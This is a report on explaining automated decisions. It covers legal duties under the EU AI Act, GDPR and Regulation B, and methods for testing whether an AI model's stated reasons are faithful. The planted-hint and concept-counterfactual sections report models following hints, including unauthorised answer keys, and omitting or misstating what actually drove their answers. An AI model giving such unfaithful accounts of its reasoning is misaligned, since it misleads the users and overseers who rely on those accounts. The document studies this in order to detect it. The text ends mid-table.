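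As of December 2026, Article 13 of the EU AI Act does not yet apply. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, but FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems shortly before then. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, attributes the delay to late technical standards and late appointment of national authorities. Article 13 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and the other uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

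Article 86 has applied since August 2026 because it is in a chapter that the Omnibus did not postpone. It is doubtful that the loan applicant could use it yet, since it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The EUR-Lex text also exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market before those rules apply, unless the design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. If courts read these provisions literally, a private bank that does not change its present model might never owe her an explanation under Article 86.

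### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law is narrower and more detailed. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must either give the specific, principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. A lender may not simply write that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

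The official commentary on Regulation B states that giving an applicant more than four reasons for an adverse credit decision is unlikely to help. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, and the lender may not omit a principal reason because its connection with creditworthiness seems odd. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may give "length of residence" as a reason without stating that the residence was too short.

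The loan applicant could therefore receive a lawful notice that reads "late payments; number of recent inquiries; income", which lists every fact the model used but not that late payments alone were enough for a denial. For lenders that use credit scores, the commentary suggests selecting the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who barely passed. This method works for a scorecard that adds up points, but the bank's rule has no points to compare.

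In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. The Court of Justice likewise held in CK's case that complexity does not remove the duty to explain. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but lenders' duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, which such guidance only interprets.

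| Rule | What it requires | Who receives it | When | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | The logic involved and the expected consequences | The person whose data it is | Around the time of obtaining the data | In force |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The procedure and principles actually applied | The same person | On request | In force |
| AI Act, Article 13 | How to interpret and use the system's output | The deployer | With the system | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
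| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the decision's main elements | The person affected | On request, after the decision | Applicable, but with doubtful effect so far |
| Regulation B | The specific principal reasons for a refusal | The credit applicant | Within 30 days, or on request | In force |

### A standard with levels

IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, grades the transparency of autonomous systems instead of setting one threshold. It has separate scales for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal proceedings. Each scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5. A system can be at level 4 for investigators and level 1 for users, and whoever commissions it can specify a level for each group in advance.

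*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard's five-level scale for users. Level 1 requires documentation of how the system works, and level 2 adds interactive training material. At level 3, the user can ask why the system just did something and get a brief answer. At level 4, the user can also ask what it would do in a given situation. Level 5 requires continuous explanation adapted to the user.

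These levels are easier to test than "meaningful information" because an assessor can see whether a system has a "why" function. But the function may give poor answers. If the bank's system answered every "why" with "late payments", it could appear to have the level 3 function while leaving out half of the grounds for the refusal. The standard defines transparency as information that is honest and relevant to the causes of an action, so this system would not meet its intent, but the assessor would need a list of required content to show what was missing. The users' scale also fits the refused applicant poorly, because the bank's employees use the system and she does not.

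### Turning a regulation into questions

*An Empirical Study on Compliance with Ranking Transparency in the Software Documentation* (Sovrano, Lognoul and Bacchelli, 2023) provides such a list for a different EU law, the Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019. This regulation requires online platforms to explain how they rank the goods and services of the businesses that depend on them. A marketplace or booking site must put the explanation in its terms and conditions, and a search engine must publish one. The explanation must cover the general rule for ranking and be available before any dispute arises. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would repeal most of this regulation too.

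The regulation demands the "main parameters" that determine ranking. Non-binding Commission guidelines add that a bare list is not enough, that the explanation should cover all the main parameters, and that it should suit an average user of the service. One of the three researchers, a specialist in EU technology law, turned both texts into yes-or-no questions. There were 17 for marketplaces and booking sites, and 19 for search engines, which must also explain how they take website design into account. The questions ask whether the documentation:

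- defines "ranking" and "main parameter";
- gives the main parameters and explains how the ranking works;
- explains why the platform chose those parameters;
- explains how, and how far, the ranking considers the characteristics of what is on sale and their relevance to consumers;
- explains what businesses can do to improve their position;
- explains whether they can pay for a better position, and with what effect.

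In one case, the law specifies a contrast by requiring marketplaces and booking sites to explain why certain parameters are the main ones *instead of others*. Search engines must give the main parameters' relative importance, so the fourth question differs between the two types of platform.

Writing the checklist also involved choices that the law did not settle. Sovrano and colleagues treat a positive answer to every question as necessary for meeting the transparency requirements, although several questions come only from the guidelines. Four of the 17 questions concern payment, so an average over all questions gives payment almost a quarter of the weight. One question originally followed the guidelines in asking about "all the main parameters". Sovrano and colleagues deleted "all" because no platform states that its list is complete, which caused problems for their scoring software. As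 a result, the question no longer requires the list to be exhaustive.

### Six platforms, three experts

Three Belgian legal experts, including the one who wrote the checklist, scored six platforms. They read each platform's main page on ranking and the pages one click away, but did not watch the videos. They scored each question from 1 ("not answered at all") to 5 (close to the legal standard), with 3 meaning "partly answered" and 4 meaning good but not fully sufficient. The word counts below are the number of pages multiplied by their average length.

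| Platform | Pages | Approximate words | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing | 16 | 15,400 | 3.54 |
| Tripadvisor | 10 | 16,500 | 2.63 |
| Amazon | 5 | 2,200 | 2.57 |
| Google | 52 | 87,300 | 2.09 |
| Booking | 7 | 4,100 | 1.75 |
| Yahoo | 3 | 500 | 1.23 |

Only Bing averaged above "partly answered", and no platform reached 4. Yahoo scored low because it relies on Bing's documentation and the experts scored only Yahoo's own pages. The overall results agree with a 2023 European Commission review, which found that basic information on ranking was potentially insufficient in many cases.

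Google's 52 pages scored well below Bing's 16, and Amazon's score came close to Tripadvisor's with about an eighth of the text, so more material evidently does not guarantee more of the required content. The experts may also have missed answers in the longer documents. They disagreed most about Bing and Google, which had the most pages, and Sovrano and colleagues suggest that the volume of text affected the ratings. They disagreed least about Yahoo, but its scores were nearly all 1, which left little room for disagreement. If three specialists had trouble finding the answers in Google's pages, a small business would too, so a low score would be fair even if the pages contained every answer.

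### What 134 other readers thought

The researchers also recruited 134 people without legal expertise from the UK and Ireland to judge Booking's and Tripadvisor's documentation on four of the questions. Participants had to answer as a business user would, rating from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the documentation explained each matter well.

| Question | Experts: Booking | Experts: Tripadvisor | Others: Booking | Others: Tripadvisor |
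|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main parameters and how ranking works | 2.3 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Why these parameters instead of others | 1.7 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| How to improve one's ranking | 4.0 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Paying for a better ranking | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.87 | 2.91 |

Both groups preferred the same platform on each question, though the lay readers' difference on payment was not statistically significant. Sovrano and colleagues' conclusion that the two sets of ratings closely align holds for the order of the platforms but not for the size of the gaps between them. On the main parameters, the experts' ratings of the platforms differed by more than two points and the lay readers' by only a quarter of a point.

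They also describe the lay readers' differences as medium to large, citing effect sizes of 0.42, 0.44, 0.60 and 0.49. This looks like a misreading, because these values almost exactly match the probability, calculated from the averages and standard deviations, that a random rating of Booking is higher than a random rating of Tripadvisor. On that measure, 0.5 means no difference, so the real differences are small. This would also explain why the non-significant result has a value of 0.49.

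On the question about payment, all three experts gave Booking the lowest possible score, meaning that its documentation did not answer the question at all, but lay readers' ratings were close to neutral. The comparison is limited because the two groups used differently worded scales and only 55 of the 134 lay readers spent more than five minutes on the documents. Still, readers who do not know what the law requires may not notice that something is missing, so lay ratings are a poor substitute for a checklist when the purpose is to find omissions.

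### Automated scoring

Sovrano and colleagues tested whether software could apply the checklist. In one approach, they had ChatGPT score each segment of the documents from 1 to 5 on each question and kept the highest score. In the other, a search program found the 20 most relevant passages for a question, and GPT-4 used them to answer yes or no. This approach also computed the Degree of Explainability (DoX) score of the answers. To compare the results with the experts' scores, they counted an expert score of 3 or more as "yes".

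| Method | Agreement with the majority of experts |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 63.89% |
| Search program with GPT-4 | 63.89% |
| Random answers | 54.63% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 53.70% |
| Always "yes" | 39.81% |

The table omits the most revealing baseline, which is always answering "no". Always answering "yes" agrees with the experts 39.81% of the time, so always answering "no" must agree 60.19% of the time. Of the 108 questions across the six platforms, the best tools matched the experts on 69, and always answering "no" would have matched them on 65. For Yahoo, all three tools agreed with the experts on 18 of 19 questions, the same number as always answering "no" would have.

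The 63.89% counts only GPT-4's yes-or-no answers, so it isn't evidence for DoX either. The researchers analysed the DoX scores separately and found them significantly higher where most experts had answered "yes", with correlations of roughly 0.5 for DoX and two related scores. This is better evidence for DoX than the earlier quiz studies, because the questions came from a regulation. It supports using the score as the researchers recommend, to flag weak passages for a lawyer to read. The language models date from June 2023, so the agreement rates are weak evidence of what current models could do.

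### Matching explanation methods to duties

Once the required content is known, a developer still has to choose a method that can produce it. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) compares ten widely used methods that work without access to a model's internals. They include SHAP, which computes Shapley values; Anchors, which finds a short rule under which the output almost always stays the same; and CEM and DiCE, which look for small changes to the input that would alter the output.

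They began with the law. A legal expert among them decided which properties each duty in the AI Act demands of an explanation. On this reading, an explanation under Article 86 must:

- include only features that influenced the output, and leave out none that did;
- stay similar for similar cases;
- be short;
- at least partly resist manipulation.

The explanation must also cover a single decision after it is made, which excludes methods that describe only a model's general behaviour. Mandatory properties have a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partly required ones 0.5.

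The researchers then rated each method from 1 to 5 on each property, starting from ratings proposed by ChatGPT and revising all of them after consulting the literature. The formula uses the legal weights to average a method's ratings within three groups (faithfulness, robustness and complexity), then averages the three group scores. For SHAP and Article 86, the group scores are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, which gives 0.80. SHAP also ranks first for Articles 13 and 14, with 0.84, and for the technical documentation that Article 11 requires, with 0.76.

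Anchors ranks second for Article 86 with a score of 0.68, although it has the lowest possible rating for stability, which the legal expert marked as mandatory. The formula lets brevity make up for this, and a rating of 1, defined as "not exhibited", counts as 0.2 instead of zero. A court would not excuse a missing mandatory element because the explanation was short, so a score meant to reflect legal duties should set a minimum for each mandatory property.

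The ranking below first place is also fragile. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul list RuleSHAP, a method that produces rules, third with a score of 0.67. Applying their formula to their ratings gives CEM and DiCE the same score, and one more point for brevity would put either of them above Anchors. The researchers varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, which did not change the rankings within each group of properties, but they did not vary the ratings, which are less certain than the weights.

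The comparison also does not test whether a method supplies the required content. Article 86 asks for the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure, and none of the ten methods can provide that, because they examine the model and not the bank. SHAP, the top-ranked method, would give the loan applicant only a score for each fact, which would not tell her how to get approved. The researchers suggest adding counterfactuals or rules to the SHAP results, which would help. They state that their scores do not prove compliance and are meaningful only relative to the methods compared. The scores can help a developer decide which methods to try first, though the reasons given for each rating are probably more useful for this than the totals.

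### Open wording and fixed lists

Legislators have good reasons to leave the required content open. "Meaningful information" has to cover phone contracts, job applications and insurance, and no single list of facts would suit them all. A precise list can be unintelligible. The expert's list in CK's case would have let a statistician check her score, but it relied on a formula, and the Court held that a complex formula is not an intelligible explanation. Detailed rules can also be easy to satisfy without helping anyone, as with the US notice that lists three factors but omits how they combined.

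When a duty to explain doesn't specify what the explanation must contain, the duty's purpose can determine the content. The Austrian social ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) says the right to explanation is often a prerequisite for claiming compensation or taking legal action. A duty interpreted by its purpose can require the information a person needs to contest a decision as well as the information they need to meet the criteria next time.

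The objection is that nobody can tell in advance whether an explanation complies, and CK's case strongly supports it. She won a final ruling in 2019, but an enforcing authority then found that the agency had already done enough. Another court needed an expert and more than five years of proceedings to learn what the words required. The contract was worth €10 a month. Few people would pursue a claim for that long, so a company that gives a vague explanation runs little risk.

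The ruling makes the duty easier to test than its wording suggests. If the bank tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with no late payments, a data protection authority can change that fact in her file, run the model again and check whether the statement is true. It can test in the same way whether a fact the bank left out would have affected the decision. These checks require access to the model but no agreement on what "meaningful" means. Whether the explanation is concise and intelligible would be a matter of judgement under any wording.

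It is therefore better to keep the statutory duty general and have a regulator publish questions for each common type of decision. The platform study shows that a lawyer can derive such questions from a general text, but also that whoever writes them makes consequential choices, such as deleting the word "all". A regulator should make those choices publicly, and neither the company being assessed nor the limits of a scoring program should determine them. For loan refusals, the questions could ask which facts the model used, how it combined them, which changes would have led to approval, and what part a human played. A bank would have to answer these questions but could word its answers to suit the applicant.

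## Whether stated reasons match what moves the output

A letter that answers every question on a regulator's list may still describe the model incorrectly. Anyone who can run the model can look for such errors with two basic tests. A *necessity* test changes or removes the factors the explanation names and checks whether the output changes. A *sufficiency* test keeps those factors, removes the others and checks whether the output stays the same.

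### Removing the named factors, or keeping only them

To test a feature attribution, we take the set *A* of features with the highest scores. Let *f(x)* be the probability that the model gives to its original output for the input *x*. The usual formulas are:

*necessity score = f(x) − f(x without A)*

*sufficiency gap = f(x) − f(A alone)*

A good attribution has a large necessity score, often called "comprehensiveness", and a sufficiency gap near zero. Testers commonly repeat the calculation with the top feature, the top two and so on, and average the results.

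Necessity and sufficiency tests can give opposite results for the same attribution. The loan model refuses or approves, so *f* is 1 or 0. Shapley values rank late payments first among the applicant's three facts. If we remove the late payments, the model still refuses her, so the necessity score is 0, the worst possible. If we keep only the late payments and make the other facts favourable, the model also refuses her, so the sufficiency gap is 0, the best possible.

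The next table shows the results of testing each fact alone. Necessity is the share of runs in which the output changes, and sufficiency is the share in which it stays the same. In the last column, each of the other facts is equally likely to be adverse or favourable.

| Fact | Necessity | Sufficiency, others favourable | Sufficiency, others random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0 | 1 | 1 |
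| Many inquiries | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Low income | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

Like Northcott's measure, testing necessity one fact at a time gives no credit to any fact, even though late payments alone are a sufficient reason for the refusal. The sufficiency scores depend on what replaces the removed facts. The model refuses five of the eight possible files, so it would refuse 0.625 of random files with no fact kept, and the 0.75 for inquiries is only 0.125 higher.

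Using both tests on the same explanation is more informative than using either alone. A letter that names only late payments passes the sufficiency test and fails the necessity test, which shows that something else in the file is also enough for a refusal. Neither result identifies what that is, and testing the remaining facts one at a time would not find it, because inquiries and income lead to a refusal only together. A tester would have to try combinations, and a file with 18 facts has 153 pairs and 816 sets of three.

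### Inputs made unnatural by deletion

A model needs a complete input, so a tester who removes a fact has to replace it with something. A blank or the word "unknown" may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response may reveal little about how it treats real files. If the bank's past applications with a blank income field mostly ended in default, the blank could itself cause a refusal, making it look as if income does not matter.

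Retraining the model without the feature avoids giving it unfamiliar inputs, but Dembinsky and colleagues warn that retraining can change the model in uncontrolled ways. They also point out that removing a feature may have no effect if another carries the same information. For example, deleting monthly income would change nothing if the file also gave annual income.

Their review sorts measures of explanation quality by seven desirable properties, including brevity, stability and speed. The most common is fidelity, which is close to what "faithfulness" means here, and 18 of the 41 groups of measures address it directly. Tests that alter features in an order guided by the explanation come from 75 publications. The only group with more, at 119, compares explanations with a known right answer. Dembinsky and colleagues caution that when this answer comes from human annotators, the comparison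 tends to measure plausibility, because a model need not reason as the annotators do. A safer comparison uses a simple model whose rule is known, like the bank's one-line rule. The review uses "coverage" differently, to mean that a method can produce an explanation for every case, whatever the explanation contains.

Dembinsky and colleagues found published uses with written explanations for only two of the 41 groups. Their literature search ended in January 2025, and much of the work on language models' stated reasons is more recent.

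### The three factors a language model names

Testing written reasons requires someone to decide which factors the text names. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having models choose factors from a fixed list. In one task, a model read an invented client's profile with 18 fields, such as age, assets and financial goals, and recommended one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, it rated the risk of a chatbot prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages from eight categories, such as profanity and attempts to extract data. Each task had 100 cases. In both tasks, the model also named, in order, the three factors that had most influenced its answer.

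Pawar and colleagues then scored each factor *f* by running the model on altered inputs, three times for each alteration:

*PN(f) = the share of runs in which changing only f changes the output*

*PS(f) = the share of runs in which keeping f and removing the other changeable information preserves the output*

They count eight models in their tests, but four are GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort. The others are three Claude models and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the table, agreement is a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

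| Average across models | Advisor task | Risk task |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of the stated order with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Agreement of the stated order with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An unnamed factor beat the weakest named one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed factor beat the weakest named one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The 57.6% is weaker evidence against the model's stated reasons than it seems. If a model picked three of the 18 fields at random and no scores were tied, an unnamed field would outscore the weakest named one in all but one of the 816 possible selections. The comparison also uses the highest of 15 unnamed scores, each based on only three runs, which favours fields that scored high by luck. Still, the strongest unnamed field had an average necessity score of 0.698, above the second and third named fields (0.583 and 0.482). An employee who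 relied on the model's list would often miss a field about as influential as those on it.

Part of the disagreement comes from the prompt, which called for a single ranking of factors but included instructions to consider both whether the outcome would change if a factor were different (necessity) and whether that factor alone would determine the outcome (sufficiency). In the advisor task, the measured orders for necessity and sufficiency correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35, so no ranking could have matched both well.

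More reasoning helped models choose factors but did not consistently help them rank those factors. In the advisor task, GPT-5.4 left out a field with a higher sufficiency score in 76% of cases without reasoning and in 40% at the highest reasoning setting. In the risk task, models named attempts to bypass safety rules most often, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the rating more.

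The scores also depend on how much the tester changes the input, so "necessary" has a definite meaning only for a specified change. Pawar and colleagues normally replaced a client's field with the most different valid value, because they suspected that "unknown" might itself affect the recommendation. Their sufficiency test for advisors still set the other 17 fields to "unknown", so it is more exposed to that problem. For two Claude models in the risk task, the first-named factor had a necessity score of 0.706 when the researchers replaced the passage with one from a contrasting category, but only 0.311 when they used another passage of the same kind.

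These tests detect an omitted factor if it can change or preserve the output by itself, but they miss factors that work only in combination. The necessity ranking would also leave out a case like the applicant's, because all three of her facts would score zero and Pawar and colleagues excluded responses whose scores were all equal. The inputs were synthetic and the company cannot release them, so other researchers would have to build their own to repeat the study.

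### Concepts in the model's own words

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, tested explanations that models wrote freely. A second language model listed the concepts in a question, such as two people's ages or occupations, and rewrote the question with one concept changed or removed. It also read the explanations and recorded which concepts they implied were influential. This gives two numbers for each concept *C* in a question:

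*CE(C) = the average divergence between the model's answers to the altered questions and to the original*

*EE(C) = the average share of explanations, for the original and altered questions, that imply C influenced the answer*

The divergence is zero when the model gives each answer as often after the change as before it, and it grows as the frequencies differ more. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between CE and EE across its concepts. The score is high if explanations mostly mention the concepts that affect the model's answers and leave out those that do not.

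Matton and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two men helping with a bake sale, one rich and one low-income, was generally incompetent. The model almost always answered that this could not be determined, explaining that what the men were doing was ambiguous. Its explanations always mentioned the men's tasks, which had almost no effect on the answer (CE 0.03), but never their wealth, which had a large effect (CE 0.64). When the researchers removed the information about wealth, the model frequently chose the man who had asked for help. They suggest that safety training makes models decline such questions when a social group is involved, which the explanations did not mention.

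GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on this question and GPT-4o scored −0.34, but GPT-3.5's explanations also left out wealth almost every time, even though wealth had a CE of 0.28. A correlation can stay high when explanations omit a strong influence, so the individual gaps between CE and EE are more useful than the score. Across 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the oldest model's lead may be chance. On 30 medical questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30 and GPT-4o 0.34.

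The method can find an omission that nobody suspected in advance, as long as the concept appears in the question. It can also find concepts that explanations cite but that have no effect. Because it changes one concept at a time, it would find no effect for any of the loan applicant's three facts. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that it also has trouble with concepts that normally occur together. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that applying the method to breast cancer records produced medically inconsistent patient descriptions. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for concept-based explanations, uses an explicit causal model of the concepts, so that changing one also changes those that depend on it before the new text is written.

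### Planted hints

A tester can also add an influence on purpose. The model first answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint pointing to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the tester checks whether it acknowledged the hint in the reasoning it wrote before its second answer.

Chen and colleagues ran a version of this experiment in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their finding that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer a hint suggested. A Claude model judged that the hint was acknowledged in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was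 74.8%. Young attributes the rise partly to more explicit hints, so the percentages depend on the experiment as well as the model.

The choice of judge also changes the results. Young's second method searched for telltale words first and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models.

| What the hint consisted of | Acknowledged, by the Claude judge | Acknowledged, by word search and panel |
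|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data tags | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer a grading program expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion has the highest rate under the word search, which accepted any mention of the professor, and the second-lowest under the Claude judge, which had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's view. Young concludes that models disclose social pressure least often, but this holds only under the judge's stricter requirement. Anyone designing such a test has to specify whether an explanation must include a mention of an influence or an acknowledgment of relying on it.

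By an approximate word count, the models also acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Someone who sees only the answer will therefore usually not learn about the hint. A brief answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, so the gap does not establish suppression, as Young interprets it.

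A tester who plants a hint can reliably detect when a model's explanation omits that hint's influence, because the tester knows it is there. The test gives no information about influences already in the question, and it misses a hint that agrees with the answer the model would have given anyway, because the answer doesn't change. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* adds that such tests become less informative as newer models get harder to sway. The models Young tested were still easy to sway, with hints changing between 20% and 45% of their answers on average, depending on the model.

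### What a short explanation may leave out

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. A network performs a vast number of operations at once, so any account of a few paragraphs has to leave much out. The account could omit the hint and still describe part of the process correctly.

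In their experiments on three small models, at least 80% of the reasoning failed the hint test in every setting. Replacing the failed reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, so in those cases the text had been contributing to the answer. The models also wrote reasoning 128 times per question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had almost a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. With the other kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference.

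They also separated two routes by which a hint could affect the answer. Let *p(question, reasoning)* be the probability of the hinted answer given a question and a piece of reasoning:

*direct effect = average of p(hinted question, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)*

*indirect effect = average of p(original question, reasoning written after the hint) − p(original question, original reasoning)*

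With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for each of the three models and tasks, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. Some of the hint's influence therefore passed through the reasoning text.

This is good evidence that the reasoning affected the answer, but it does little for the reader. Someone who reads one explanation gains nothing from the fact that another attempt might have mentioned the professor. If the hint shaped the arguments, a reader who does not know about it will take them for independent support. Passing the three-dots test therefore does not excuse failing the hint test, because, as *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out, reasoning can be necessary for an answer and still omit information in the prompt that matters.

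Zaman and Srivastava are right that no short explanation can list every influence, so an omission is a defect only if the required content includes the missing item. If an explanation must disclose any suggested answer in the prompt, leaving out the professor's hint is a failure, however the hint took effect, but it is not a failure if the explanation only has to give the scientific grounds for the answer. A regulator could require loan refusal letters to state every set of facts that was enough for a refusal. A letter that named only late payments would then be true but incomplete.

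For models with many inputs, the requirement would need a threshold for which factors count, such as changing the output in at least half of the runs. It would also have to specify how much the tester changes each factor, since Pawar and colleagues' scores fell by more than half when they made a smaller change.

### Predicting answers to new inputs

Another way to avoid demanding a complete list is to ask whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's other answers. A predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a similar new question, and guesses the model's answer to the new one, first without the explanation and then with it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls its measure the normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

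*NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)*

An NSG of 1 means that the explanation removes every error, and a negative value means that it misleads.

Suppose the new inputs are the six files that differ from the applicant's in one or two facts, and the model refuses four of them. A predictor who knows only that the model refused her might guess "refuse" each time and get four right. A predictor who also reads "because of your late payments" might expect a refusal exactly when a file has late payments. This predictor would get five right, for an NSG of 0.5, missing only the file in which she clears her late payments and changes nothing else, which the model still refuses.

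If the test had used only the three files that differ in a single fact, the predictor would have made no errors without the letter and one error with it. The choice of new inputs therefore determines which omissions affect the result. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes its new inputs from real records that differ in at most two features, which avoids most unnatural inputs and can expose some combined effects. It used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, with five language models as predictors.

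All 18 models' explanations helped the predictors, with NSGs from 11% to 36.5%. The average NSG was 43% on diabetes but only 6% on moral dilemmas. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

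The gain does not show that a model's explanation describes its own process. When the researchers replaced the explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer, the average NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They reasonably take this drop as evidence of self-knowledge, but roughly nine tenths of the gain remained, probably because different models use similar criteria for such cases.

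The benefit may also be limited to structured records. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied a prediction test to unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. The explanations of two Qwen models did not help any of five predictors. After training meant to improve them, the explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, however, describes its results as positive. Predictors in these studies are mostly language models, although *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also tests human users.

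An explanation can pass a prediction test and still misdescribe how the model works, since different mechanisms can give the same outputs. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) argues that many tests described as measuring faithfulness instead measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. An error about the mechanism matters little to the applicant, but an engineer who has to correct the model needs to know which of its parts produce the refusal.

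## Accounting for a model's internal workings

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* look for the parts of a network that produce a behaviour and try to describe what those parts do. They often present the result as a circuit. But nobody can test a claim about "the circuit for refusals" until someone has specified five things:

- the *model*;
- the *behaviour*;
- the *inputs* on which the model shows the behaviour;
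- the *output measure*, a number that records how strongly the model shows it;
- the *comparison input*, which supplies replacement values when testers remove a part.

### The five parts of the target

The most studied circuit in a language model comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, a model with about 120 million parameters, continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They made their inputs by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the output as Mary's logit minus John's, where a *logit* is the raw score a model gives a possible next word before it converts scores into probabilities. For comparison, they filled the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name was the right answer.

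Changing any of the five choices can change the answer. In the larger GPT-2 medium, some of the components that most directly affected the output did not attend to the two names, so the account of GPT-2 small cannot be applied to it unchanged. The answer also depends on the inputs. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%.

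The same model can look nearly perfect or mediocre depending on how its output is measured. GPT-2 small preferred the right name, "Mary", to "John" 99.3% of the time, but gave "Mary" an average probability of only 49%. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the model's own continuation was the right name and reports 92%, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%. The studies also used different sentences, so the measure does not explain all of the difference in scores. Still, comparing two names does not test whether the model would write a name at all, so a circuit found with that measure can leave out the parts of the model that make it write one.

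The comparison input plays the same role as the contrast in a why-question. Craver and Kaplan's standard of completeness also depends on that contrast. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the comparison sentence replaces a name with a random one, the behavior to be explained becomes choosing the right name over a random name.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 *attention heads*, components that move information between words. Some heads detect that John appears twice. Others use this to steer attention away from John, and *name mover heads* copy the remaining name to the output.

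To test the circuit, let *F(C)* be the average logit difference when testers remove every head outside circuit *C*, and *F(M)* the average for the full model *M*. The notation *C∖K* means *C* without the parts in *K*. Wang and colleagues set three criteria:

- *Faithfulness*: |*F(M)* − *F(C)*| is small.
- *Completeness*: for every subset *K* of the circuit, |*F(C∖K)* − *F(M∖K)*| is small.
- *Minimality*: for every part *v* of the circuit, there is a set *K* of its other parts such that removing *v* as well as *K* changes *F* a lot.

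Faithfulness here concerns only the output. The full model scored 3.56 and the circuit scored 0.46 lower, which is 87% of the full model's score. Every part of the circuit passed the minimality test, although some parts changed the score by only about 1% of the full model's score.

Completeness was the hardest criterion to meet. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets that a search program built up to maximize the gap. The gaps were small for the random subsets and the classes, but the search program found gaps of up to 3.09, which is also 87% of the original difference.

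A faithful circuit can be incomplete. Suppose, for example, that the bank's network has two components, L and C. L is active when a file has late payments, and C is active when a file has both many inquiries and a low income. Activating either one is enough to make the network refuse. A researcher proposes that L alone is the circuit for refusals. We remove a component by setting it to its value on a file with no adverse facts, which makes it inactive.

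| Inputs | Refusals: full model | Refusals: circuit with L only | Full model without L | Circuit without L |
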